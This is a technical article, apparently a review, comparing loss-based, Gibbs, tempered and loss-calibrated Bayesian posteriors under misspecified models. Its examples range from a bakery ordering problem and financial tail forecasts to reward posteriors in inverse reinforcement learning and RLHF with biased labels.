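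The table below gives the limits for the original bakery, where demand has a standard deviation of 2. The last row is for Lai and colleagues' method of scoring the averaged forecast.

| Method | Posterior for $\theta$ in the limit | Order | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes, exact or variational | a point at 0 | 1.28 | 0.444 |
| Loss-calibrated variational inference | a point at 0 | 1.28 | 0.444 |
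| Tempering with a fixed $\eta$ | a point at 0 | 1.28 | 0.444 |
| Tempering with $\eta=1/(3n)$ | mean 0, variance 3 | 2.56 | 0.351 |
| Gibbs posterior on squared error | a point at 0 | 1.28 | 0.444 |
| Gibbs posterior on the decision loss | a point at 1.28 | 2.56 | 0.351 |
| Scoring the averaged forecast | mean 0, variance 3 | 2.56 | 0.351 |

### Reusing a tailored posterior

Suppose the costs reverse, so an unsold loaf costs 90p and a missed sale costs 10p. The best order is the 0.1 quantile of demand, −2.56. Ordinary Bayes orders −1.28, again with an expected loss of 0.444. If the baker reuses the Gibbs posterior from the old costs, the forecast is centred on 1.28 and its 0.1 quantile is 0, so the baker orders 0, with an expected loss of 0.798. Compared with ordinary Bayes, the Gibbs posterior saved £9 a day on the original decision but loses £35 a day on the new one.

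The damage depends on how different the new decision is. This table gives the expected loss for several target quantiles:

| Target quantile | Ordinary Bayes | Gibbs posterior tailored to 0.9 | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.351 | 0.351 |
| 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.573 | 0.560 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.956 | 0.798 |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.798 | 0.351 |

The tailored posterior does better than ordinary Bayes for every quantile above about 0.73, so a moderate change in costs does not remove its advantage. If the baker must use one posterior for both the 0.9 and the 0.1 decisions, the tailored one is better only if fewer than about one in five decisions are at the 0.1 quantile.

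Recomputing the Gibbs posterior from the original data with the new costs would move it to $\theta=-1.28$ and give the right order. The baker would then have two posteriors for average demand, one concentrated at 128 loaves above the usual day and the other at 128 loaves below it. The two methods that produce a forecast with a variance of 4 avoid this problem because, in this example, that forecast is the true distribution and gives the right order at any quantile.

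This sensitivity extends beyond quantiles. Mühlemann and Ziegel (2025), in *T-calibration in semi-parametric models*, study *consistent* losses, whose expected value is lowest at the true value of a chosen quantity, such as the mean. Squared error is one of many losses that are consistent for the mean. If a model of the mean is right, the same parameter minimizes all of them, but if the model is wrong, the best parameter usually changes with the loss.

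In one of their examples, the true mean of an outcome is $X^2$, where $X$ is a standard normal input, and the model is a straight line $bX$. Squared error selects $b=0$. One family of consistent losses corresponds to an investment decision, in which an investor pays a price $c$ to receive the outcome if the predicted mean is at least $c$. For a price of 4, the best slopes are 2 and −2. The line $2X$ reaches 4 at $X=2$, as the true curve does, so the investor decides correctly for every positive $X$ but misses the good opportunities below −2. For a price of 1, the best slopes are 1 and −1. An investor who reused the line $X$ at a price of 4 would buy only if $X$ were at least 4, missing almost every good opportunity.

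Every slope is Pareto optimal, meaning no other slope does at least as well under all consistent losses and better under some. So no single straight line can be the right summary of the data for all investors.

### When the limits agree

If the model is right, the choice of method matters much less. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1, as the baker's model assumes. Ordinary Bayes, loss calibration, tempering with a fixed $\eta$, and both Gibbs posteriors then settle at $\theta=0$ and lead to an order of 1.28, which is now the best order. Tempering with $\eta=1/(3n)$ leads to an order of 2.56, because it keeps the forecast variance at 4 whatever the true variance is. This raises the expected loss from 0.176 to 0.258.

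Methods that agree in the limit can still converge at different rates. Jewson notes that many losses would recover the true parameter under a correct model, with some loss of efficiency. For the baker, the estimate from the decision loss has a variance of about $2.9/n$, compared with $1/n$ for the sample mean, because the slope of the check loss depends only on whether demand was above or below the order, not on how far. After a hundred days, estimation error adds about 26p a day to the expected loss with the decision loss and 9p with ordinary Bayes. This 17p difference is small compared with the £9 a day that the wrong model costs when the true standard deviation is 2.

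The limits also agree if the model is wrong but the KL-optimal parameter implies the right action. If a missed sale and an unsold loaf cost the same, the best order is the median of demand, which is 0, and ordinary Bayes settles on that order despite the wrong standard deviation. Agreement is more common when there are only a few possible actions. In the plant example, if overheating had a loss of 5 instead of 50, the operator should shut down only when the probability of overheating is above 20%. The model's long-run figure of 0.6% and the true figure of 10.6% are both below that, so both would lead to running the plant.

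An analyst who does not know the truth can look for this kind of agreement in the data. Mühlemann and Ziegel prove a partial converse of the result for correct models. If one parameter is best under every consistent loss, and the model can shift all its predictions up or down by a small constant, then the model's predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that among cases with the same prediction, the prediction is right for those cases as a group. Checking calibration requires only the predictions and the outcomes, and is much easier than checking that a model is correct.

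The baker could check calibration by counting shortages. If the model were right, demand would exceed the order that ordinary Bayes recommends on about 10 of the next hundred days, but here it would do so on about 26. The baker could also compare the Gibbs posteriors for the 0.9 and 0.1 quantiles, which should settle at the same $\theta$ if the model is right. Here they settle 2.56 apart, and after a hundred days the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates is only about 0.46.

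A model can pass the check and still be wrong. For example, a constant order of 2.56 is calibrated for the 0.9 quantile, but if demand depends on the weather, a model that uses the forecast could lead to better orders.

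## Do loss-based posteriors predict and decide better in experiments?

A posterior fitted to one score usually forecasts better on that score than the ordinary posterior when the model is wrong in a way that affects the score. The gains are often small, and the same posterior can do much worse on other scores. When the model is right, the ordinary posterior does at least as well. Nearly all of this evidence comes from scoring forecasts, and very little from measuring losses from real decisions.

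### Forecasting one tail of the market

An investor who fears a crash needs good forecasts of large losses and can put up with poor ones for ordinary days. Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2020), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, build this priority into a Gibbs posterior. For each parameter value, they forecast every past observation from the ones before it and add up the scores. One of their scores is the *censored score*. Written so that lower is better, it is

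$$S(p,x)=\begin{cases}-\log p(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } A,\\[2pt] -\log\int_{A^c}p(y)\,dy & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the region of interest, such as the lowest 10% of returns, and $A^c$ is everything outside it. If the return lands in $A$, the score is the ordinary log loss. If it lands outside, the score depends only on the total probability that the forecast gave to landing outside, so the forecast's shape there has no effect. When $A$ covers every possible return and the learning rate is 1, the method is ordinary Bayes.

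They simulated 2,500 daily returns whose volatility drifts over time and whose large falls are bigger than their large rises. They then fitted three models, all of them wrong:

- an ARCH model, which has normal noise and a variance that depends on the previous day's return;
- a GARCH model, whose variance also depends on the previous day's variance, so that turbulent periods can last;
- a weighted mixture of a GARCH forecast and an ARCH forecast with skewed noise, in which only the weight is unknown.

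They fitted each model to the first 500 returns, forecast the next one, added it to the data and continued in this way for 2,000 forecasts. These are the average scores for the ARCH model, the crudest of the three:

| Posterior fitted to | Log score | Lower 10% tail | Upper 10% tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution (ordinary Bayes) | 1.361 | 0.409 | 0.275 |
| Lower 10% tail | 1.444 | 0.394 | 0.383 |
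| Upper 10% tail | 3.007 | 1.416 | 0.240 |

Each posterior did best on its own score. Focusing on the lower tail improved the lower-tail score by 0.015, and focusing on the upper tail improved the upper-tail score by 0.035. Since these are log scores, the focused forecasts gave the outcomes about 1.5% and 3.5% more probability on a typical day.

The losses elsewhere were far larger. The posterior fitted to the upper tail typically gave the actual return about a fifth of the density the ordinary posterior did. The true upper tail is thin, and a normal distribution can approximate it only by narrowing and shifting upwards, so it describes falls very poorly.

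For the lower tail, the advantage over ordinary Bayes became visible only after about 600 forecasts, when the posterior was based on about 1,100 returns. This partly reflects how many forecasts it takes to detect a gain of 0.015, so the method may work with fewer than 1,100 observations.

### When the likelihood was right after all

Discarding a likelihood wastes information if the likelihood is right. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (*Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction*, 2021) tested this by fitting a GARCH model to simulated returns from three processes. One was the GARCH model itself. In another, jumps in volatility tended to coincide with falls in price, which skews the returns. In the third, the persistence of volatility depended on its level.

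They used seven scores, including the log score, censored scores for four tails and the *interval score*. For a 95% interval from $l$ to $u$, the interval score is

$$(u-l)+40\,(l-x)_+ +40\,(x-u)_+ ,$$

which penalizes both wide intervals and intervals that miss. The smallest sample had 1,000 returns, and the averages cover 5,000 forecasts:

| True process | Lower 10% tail: ordinary | Lower 10% tail: tailored | Interval score: ordinary | Interval score: tailored |
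|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH (model right) | 0.2214 | 0.2222 | 1.185 | 1.188 |
| Skewed returns | 0.3753 | 0.3336 | 2.347 | 2.203 |
| Varying persistence | 0.4239 | 0.4172 | 7.073 | 7.092 |

When the model was correct, the ordinary posterior matched or narrowly beat the tailored one on all seven scores. Its interval score, for example, was 0.2% lower. Fitting the posterior to the wrong target also did little harm. The posterior fitted to the upper 20% tail had a log score of 0.056, against 0.043 for the ordinary posterior. With skewed returns, fitting to the same tail raised the log score from 0.564 to 0.920.

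Theory predicts a small loss of efficiency with four parameters and at least a thousand observations. In the bakery example with a correct model, fitting the decision loss raised the daily cost by about 1% after a hundred days, and that increase shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The simulations in both studies started with at least 500 observations, so they provide little evidence about small samples, where the likelihood's efficiency matters most.

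Tailoring cut the interval score by 6% when returns were skewed but raised it slightly when only the model's persistence was wrong. A symmetric normal forecast can't fit both tails of a skewed distribution, so it matters which tail the analyst favours. If the true returns are also symmetric, fitting by likelihood involves less of a compromise.

### Did the variational approximation cost accuracy?

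The GARCH model is small enough for Markov chain Monte Carlo, so Frazier and colleagues could compare a nearly exact Gibbs posterior with a variational approximation that treats the four parameters as independent. On the score used for fitting, the two never differed by more than 0.0015, so the approximation made little difference for the task the posterior was meant for. On other scores they differed by up to 0.05, mostly in cases where the focused posterior was already doing badly.

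They also prove that, in large samples, the two sets of forecasts converge in total variation. But the experiment is an easy case for variational inference, because thousands of observations leave little uncertainty about four parameters. Only their larger models need an approximation, and for those they had no exact posterior to compare with.

One of these larger models was a mixture of 20 autoregressive models with 81 parameters, fitted to between 500 and 2,500 observations from a different nonlinear process with heavy-tailed noise. Tailoring helped very little. It lowered the interval score from 5.59 to 5.55 and the upper 10% tail score from 0.263 to 0.259, but left the lower 10% tail score slightly worse, at 0.346 instead of 0.345. A flexible mixture can probably fit most of the distribution, so focusing on one part of it gains little. Tailoring to one score can still worsen another.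 The posterior fitted to the lower 10% tail had an interval score of 7.28, about 30% worse than ordinary inference.

### Results from a forecasting competition

Forecasters in the 2018 M4 competition predicted 100,000 real time series and were ranked on their prediction intervals by a scaled version of the interval score. The team that came fourth used maximum likelihood to fit an exponential smoothing model, which gives recent observations more weight. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues used the same model for the 23,000 annual series but replaced the likelihood with the interval score.

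Changing the objective lowered the mean score from 34.90 to 34.04 and the median from 15.49 to 14.70, the lowest median among the five methods. The focused version also had the best score on 5,823 series, more than any other method, while the maximum likelihood version was best on 5,076. This is good evidence for the new objective, because the two versions share the same model.

It is also evidence for better models. The competition's winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had a mean score of 23.90 on the same series. It improved on the maximum likelihood version by about 13 times as much as focusing did. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues attribute the high means of both exponential smoothing versions to very poor forecasts for about 1% of the series. Focusing the posterior can't fix such forecasts if the model can't forecast those series well with any parameter values.

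Frazier and colleagues used the 81-parameter mixture to forecast the competition's 4,227 daily series. It ranked 11th of 12 methods by mean interval score and sixth by median, but it was the best method on 858 series, the second-highest count. They consider the number of wins the fairer measure because the method aims at accuracy on each series separately. But someone using all the forecasts would care about the large misses that the mean reflects. The comparison doesn't include the same mixture fitted by likelihood, so we can't tell how much fitting with the interval score contributed to the results.

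### Why not improve the model instead?

The usual objection to these methods is that the analyst should spend the effort on a better model. Wang and Blei's advice for variational inference was similar. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues' results allow a direct test, because they fitted three models to the same data with and without focusing. Each cell gives the score of the ordinary posterior, then that of the focused one:

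| Model | Simulated, lower 10% | Simulated, upper 10% | S&P 500, lower 10% | S&P 500, upper 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | 0.409, 0.394 | 0.275, 0.240 | 0.498, 0.466 | 0.419, 0.409 |
| GARCH | 0.394, 0.384 | 0.275, 0.235 | 0.425, 0.421 | 0.357, 0.357 |
| Mixture | 0.390, 0.387 | 0.245, 0.241 | 0.424, 0.425 | 0.359, 0.358 |

For the S&P 500, the objection is right. Switching from ARCH to GARCH helped far more than focusing the ARCH model, and focusing the GARCH model brought almost no further gain. Share price volatility comes in long spells, which GARCH can describe and ARCH can't.

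In the simulated upper tail, replacing ARCH with GARCH did not improve ordinary Bayes, because the main fault there was missing skew and both models are symmetric. Focusing the crude ARCH model gave a better score (0.240) than ordinary Bayes with the mixture (0.245), even though the mixture includes a skewed component. An analyst who doesn't know which fault matters for the task may therefore improve the wrong part of the model.

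The mixture gained only a little from focusing, but its components were fixed in advance, so the focused posterior could adjust only a single weight. This limited the possible gains, whatever the quality of the model.

A neural network experiment by Frazier and colleagues points the other way from the S&P 500 results. The outcome was a weighted sum of three inputs, and the weights varied with the third input, which changed gradually over time. They trained a small Bayesian network on the previous outcome alone, then added the first input, the second or both:

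| Information given to the network | Log score, ordinary | Lower 10% tail, ordinary | Lower 10% tail, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous outcome | 1.607 | 0.489 | 0.460 |
| With input 1 | 1.451 | 0.494 | 0.435 |
| With input 2 | 1.536 | 0.428 | 0.396 |
| With both inputs | 1.390 | 0.483 | 0.394 |

Extra information steadily improved the ordinary posterior's log score, but its lower-tail score was hardly better with both inputs than with neither. The gain from tailoring grew from 0.029 to 0.089. The new information seems to have mainly improved the ordinary posterior's fit to the bulk of the distribution, where most observations lie. So a better model doesn't always make the choice of loss less important, although it did in most of these experiments.

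Researchers can also improve the model and change the inference together. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, do both for physical models. They add correction terms to the governing equations, learn these along with the physical parameters, and use a loss that scores the averaged forecast, as Morningstar and colleagues do. In a model of a contaminant spreading through porous ground, this gave better predictive uncertainty and less biased parameter estimates than standard inference. They describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests how the approach might work where every available equation is a simplification.

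### Fitting a classifier to its mistakes

In classification, the loss of interest is often the share of misclassified cases. Jiang and Tanner (2008), in *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data-mining*, use this loss directly, without a probability model for the labels. They put a prior on which candidate variables the classifier uses, and give conditions under which the classifier's error rate is close to the best achievable, even with many more candidates than observations.

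A small example shows how the two losses can lead to different decisions. Suppose half of a plant's pumps vibrate and half don't, and that 60% of the vibrating pumps and 10% of the quiet ones are faulty. The best rule is to call a pump faulty if it vibrates, which is wrong 25% of the time. The operator models the probability of a fault as $1/(1+e^{c-x})$, where $x$ is 1 for a vibrating pump and 0 for a quiet one, and only $c$ is unknown. With enough data, the ordinary posterior concentrates at $c\approx1.16$. This gives vibrating pumps a 46% chance of a fault and quiet ones 24%, so the operator calls every pump healthy and is wrong 35% of the time.

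A Gibbs posterior on the misclassification rate instead favours values of $c$ between 0 and 1, all of which lead to the best rule, but it doesn't give the probability of a fault. If the operator's model also let the effect of vibration vary, ordinary Bayes would recover both true probabilities, and therefore the best rule. The misclassification loss is therefore most useful when there are too many variables, or too little knowledge, to find the right form for the model.

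### Tuning a posterior to a causal effect

Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, keep the likelihood and choose the learning rate according to the quantity of interest. They estimate the effects of policies by predicting what would have happened in each treated place without the policy. Their model assumes that a few hidden trends drive the outcomes in all the places, and this assumption may be wrong. They try several learning rates and score each posterior by the squared error of its mean plus its interval score.

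Computing the score requires the true effect, which is usually unknown, but the effect is zero in places that never received the policy. The learning rate is therefore chosen by hiding 20% of the outcomes from those places, predicting them and keeping the rate with the best score.

In a simulated regression with 500 people, a hidden factor influenced both who received a treatment and how they fared. The best learning rate was near 1 when this factor was weak and fell as it grew stronger. Tempering widened the posterior and moved it towards the true effect. Because tempering pulls a posterior towards its prior, it reduces the bias only if the prior lies on the same side of the biased estimate as the true effect.

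On simulated data, the tempered posterior did about as well as matrix completion, a standard way to fill in missing outcomes from hidden trends, when the model was right, and did better as hidden confounding grew. On data about smoking in California, the selected learning rate was 0.5, and the tempered posterior had lower interval scores and, in most years, lower squared bias.

Results for a French industrial policy were less uniform. The interval score fell from 2.08 to 0.73 for firm entries and from 1.33 to 0.49 for employment, but only from 0.53 to 0.47 for firm exits. The reduction for exits is 11%, although the paper's text reports 35% to 65% in all cases. For firm entries, the squared bias was about three times that of matrix completion.

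The selected learning rates in the French data were between 1.5 and 2, so the method gave the data more weight than ordinary Bayes, which uses a rate of 1. These comparisons don't include an ordinary posterior, so the improvements could come from the Bayesian factor model itself rather than from tuning the learning rate.

### From scores to decisions

Some of these results come close to real decisions. Banks use *value at risk*, a level that returns should fall below on a stated share of days, to limit their exposure. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues computed such levels from the ARCH model. An investor who owns an asset fears the lower level, and one who has bet against it fears the upper level. Returns should pass each level on 10% of days:

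| Returns | Below lower level: ordinary | Below lower level: focused on lower tail | Above upper level: ordinary | Above upper level: focused on upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 11.7% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| US dollar index | 7.3% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| S&P 500 | 8.1% | 9.6% | 6.0% | 7.8% |

The focused posterior was closer to 10% in every case. But a posterior focused on the opposite tail could be useless. In the simulation, 47% of returns fell below the lower level computed from the posterior fitted to the upper tail.

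Results for *expected shortfall*, the average return on the days beyond such a level, were weaker. Focusing clearly helped with the lower tail of the dollar index but made no clear difference for the most extreme 10% of S&P 500 returns in either direction.

The interval score can be read as a decision loss. For a 95% interval, it equals 40 times the sum of two check losses, one for the lower end as a 2.5% quantile and one for the upper end as a 97.5% quantile. The check loss was the baker's cost, so reporting an interval amounts to placing two bread orders with different costs. The 6% reduction in the interval score under skewed returns is therefore also a 6% reduction in the combined cost of those two orders. This supports the bakery calculation, though the evidence is for extreme quantiles and comes from simulated data.

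There is little other Bayesian evidence on actual decision losses. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues suggest that the update could use losses from choosing a portfolio or meeting energy demand, but they test only scoring rules. Experiments that build a Gibbs posterior from the losses of inventory, investment or medical treatment decisions seem to be rare or nonexistent.

The closest body of work is *decision-focused learning*, a non-Bayesian approach that trains a prediction model on the cost of the decisions its predictions lead to. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver choosing between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost depends on a feature $x$, such as the weather. The best choice changes at about $x=1$. A least-squares line fits the costs well overall but puts the change at $x=4$, so the driver chooses the wrong route when $x$ is between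 1 and 4. A line that fits worse but crosses a cost of 1 near $x=1$ gives nearly perfect decisions.

Liu reports the same trade-off that appears in the Bayesian experiments. Training on the decision loss can do better when the model class is wrong, but it learns more slowly when the class is right, because turning a prediction into a decision loses information. In the example, observations far from $x=1$ barely affect the choice of route, though they would help estimate the line if the linear model were correct.

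This parallel raises the question of whether a posterior is needed at all. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the forecasts from their posterior approach those of an analyst who picks the parameter with the best total score and allows for its sampling error. Their experiments compare a focused posterior with likelihood-based methods, but not with this simpler method. The evidence therefore supports changing the loss, but provides little evidence on whether a distribution over parameters is useful.

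No published experiment seems to compare loss-calibrated approximation, Gibbs posteriors and tempered posteriors on one decision. The closest is probably Wu and Martin's threshold problem, where a Gibbs posterior covered the true value far more often than any tempered posterior. But their test measured coverage rather than decision loss and included no loss-calibrated method. A useful experiment would fit one wrong model in all three ways, at several sample sizes, and measure the loss from the resulting decisions on new data. It would also need two controls: a better model with an ordinary posterior, and a single parameter value chosen to minimize the decision loss directly.

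## What does this imply for posteriors over reward functions?

In the examples so far, the decision-maker knew the loss and was unsure about the world. In reward learning, the loss itself is uncertain. A designer wants a robot or a language model to do what people would value but cannot write down what that is, so the designer tries to infer it from people's choices. The result is a *reward posterior*, a probability distribution over functions that assign a value to each outcome.

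The methods in the earlier sections can all be applied to a reward posterior, but none of them corrects a systematic bias in the choices. A Gibbs posterior on the decision loss gave the baker the right order despite a wrong model, but it needs observed outcomes to compute the loss, and nobody observes the true reward.

### From choices to a policy

Suppose the baker sells a rye loaf and a white loaf at the same price and wants to know which one customers value more. The usual choice likelihood is the *Boltzmann* or softmax model, in which people tend to choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If $r(A)$ is the reward of option $A$, then

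$$P(A\text{ over }B\mid r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}} .$$

The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow reward. At $\beta=0$ people choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the option with the higher reward. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the recorded choices, and Bayes' rule combines it with a prior to give a posterior over reward functions. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), for example, starts from a uniform prior, updates it after each comparison and samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

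Choices can also take the form of demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and the designer records the action $a$ taken in each state $s$. The reward of a single step is then not enough, because an action also affects what the person can do next. The likelihood uses the *Q-value* $Q^{*}_r(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

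$$P(a\mid s,r)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^{*}_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^{*}_r(s,a')}} .$$

This is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It doesn't depend on the Boltzmann model because a different model of the demonstrator gives a different likelihood, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

The designer then needs a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward, or return, of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so if the designer knows how actions lead to outcomes,

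$$\mathbb{E}_{r\mid D}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]=J_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

where $\bar r$ is the posterior mean reward. A designer who maximizes expected return can therefore replace the whole posterior with its mean. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes extracting either this mean or the most probable reward function. The width of the posterior matters only if the designer is cautious, for instance by maximizing the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior, or wants to know what to ask next.

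### Inverse temperature and learning rate

The learning rate $\eta$ from the earlier sections is easy to confuse with the inverse temperature $\beta$, which is part of the choice model. Tempering raises the likelihood from that model, with $\beta$ already included, to the power $\eta$.

Suppose that 731 of 1,000 customers choose rye. With a flat prior, the posterior for the reward gap between rye and white is approximately normal:

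| $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.72 to 2.28 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.72 to 1.28 |

Halving $\beta$ doubles the gap, because the likelihood contains only the product of the two. People who choose less reliably must have had a larger reason to choose rye 73.1% of the time. Lowering $\eta$ leaves the estimate at 1 and only widens the interval. (With an informative prior, it would also pull the estimate towards the prior mean, as it did for the plant.)

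The difference can change a decision. Suppose baking rye costs the baker an extra 1.5 on the reward scale. The estimated gap is large enough to justify baking rye with $\beta=0.5$ but not with $\beta=1$. Changing $\eta$ does not change the estimated gap in this example.

Sales at equal prices cannot determine the inverse temperature $\beta$, but it is a fact about customers that the baker could learn by varying the price. If customers split evenly when rye costs £1 more than white, the gap is worth £1 and $\beta$ is 1 per pound. If they split evenly only when rye costs £2 more, the gap is worth £2 and $\beta$ is 0.5 per pound.

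The learning rate helps with a different fault, treating repeated choices as independent. Suppose the thousand sales came from a hundred regular customers who each bought the same loaf ten times out of habit. The sales then carry only as much information as a hundred choices, so $\eta=0.1$ would give an interval of the right width. Changing $\beta$ would not fix this, because it would also change the gap.

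Designers can also let $\beta$ vary between choices. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of feedback, simulates its data with one $\beta$ for comparisons and another for demonstrations. Varying $\beta$ can change which option ranks highest, as can varying the learning rate between choices.

### How wrong is the choice model?

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the Boltzmann model does not capture people's limited ability to reason, because a person who chose exactly as it predicts would have to know the value of every action perfectly and then make random mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from their behaviour alone.

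*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared inference that used the right model of each bias with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the biases. In one example, a person in a grid looks only a few steps ahead, so they head for a nearby reward instead of a better one farther away. Under the Boltzmann model, that path is likely only if the nearby reward is not much worse than the distant one, so inference overvalues the nearby reward.

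The designer can also be wrong about which options were available. Suppose a customer who dislikes salt finds only two loaves left, with 8 and 10 grams of salt, and buys the one with 8. The baker's records wrongly list loaves with 0, 4 and 8 grams. If each gram adds half a point of reward for someone who likes salt and subtracts half a point for someone who dislikes it, and $\beta=1$, the customer's choice favours "dislikes salt" by 2.7 to 1 under the true options. Under the recorded options, it favours "likes salt" by 55 to 1. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors and finds that their effects differ greatly, with the most extreme moving the update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

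Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the choice model can ruin the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is as close as one likes to the assumed model in KL divergence and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so such a demonstrator is unlikely to arise by accident.

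Their second theorem excludes such constructions by requiring the log-probability of each action to curve downwards in the reward parameters at a rate of at least $c>0$, under both the true and the assumed model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\|^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s;\theta^{*})\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^{*})\big)\Big],$$

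where $\theta^{*}$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^{*}$ the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model. A better choice model therefore guarantees a smaller worst-case error.

For the loaves, suppose the true gap is 2 and the true $\beta$ is 0.5, but the baker assumes $\beta=1$. The inferred gap is 1, so the squared error is 1. If gaps can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, $c$ is about 0.05 and the bound is about 3.4. As choices become more predictable, $c$ shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest where people almost always choose the same option.

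Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the choice model did not cause large reward errors in simulated tasks or with real human demonstrations. Their results are for maximum likelihood but probably carry over to reward posteriors, which concentrate near the same estimate when there is plenty of data. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

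### Feedback with a consistent bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests a fixed and a varying $\beta$ on language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then trains the language model to score well on it. The researchers took about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned, and paired a correct answer with a biased one. Simulated labels favoured the biased answer in a chosen share of cases.

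Their method gives each comparison its own $\beta$. A second language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability $D_f$ that the preferred answer reflects a bias, and the formula $\beta=1/(1+e^{-k(\theta-D_f)})$ turns this into a value near 0 for suspicious labels and near 1 for others. The constants $k$ and $\theta$ come from a validation set. These are the shares of correct answers after training:

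| Labels favouring the biased answer | $\beta=1$ for every comparison | $\beta$ set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 83% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, 42.4% of the model's answers were correct, so learning from biased labels with a fixed $\beta$ nearly eliminated correct answers. At the 75% level, fixing $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as fixing it at 1.

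This follows from the choice model. If three labels in four favour the biased answer, its reward exceeds the other answer's by 1.1 at $\beta=1$ and by 11 at $\beta=0.1$, so the biased answer wins in both cases. By the same reasoning, tempering all the comparisons with one $\eta$ would also fail, although Horter and colleagues did not test this.

Let $\beta_c$ be the value for labels that favour the correct answer and $\beta_b$ the value for the others. If three of a question's four labels are biased, then starting from a gap of zero, the log-likelihood rises towards the correct answer only if $\beta_c>3\beta_b$. The judge must therefore separate good labels from bad ones sharply enough to outweigh the biased majority, using information that the labels don't contain. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage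 points. For the four types where it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point.

Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples for each type of bias to correct the judge where its scores tended to point the wrong way. They added noise to the scores and found that the resulting values of $\beta$ still helped more than they harmed, but they did not retrain the models with those values. The labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would detect bias in real people's choices.

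### Loss calibration with return as the utility

Loss calibration applies directly to posteriors over reward functions. The action is a policy $\pi$, and its utility under reward function $r$ is the return $J_r(\pi)$, plus a constant to keep it positive.

Calibration corrects only approximation error, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harm that does. They simulated a Boltzmann demonstrator in 100 random grids of 64 squares, so the likelihood was right by construction. Each demonstrator gave five demonstrations of five steps. They compared three reward posteriors:

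- ValueWalk draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo and serves as a nearly exact reference.
- AVRIL, an earlier variational method, learns a single estimate of the Q-values alongside a distribution over rewards.
- QVIRL, their own variational method, approximates a joint distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it. Going from Q-values to rewards takes one step, whereas the reverse means solving the whole planning problem.

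They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100:

| Posterior | 90% intervals that contain the true reward | Return, policy from mean reward | Return, policy for worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

A poor approximation produced a policy worse than acting at random. Replacing it with a better one that didn't take the decision into account recovered almost all of the lost return. Being cautious about the worst tenth also raised AVRIL's return by 59 points without changing its posterior. After that, loss calibration could recover at most about five points, the gap between QVIRL and ValueWalk. The 25 points between ValueWalk and the best policy are mostly due to too few demonstrations, which covered at most 25 of the 64 squares.

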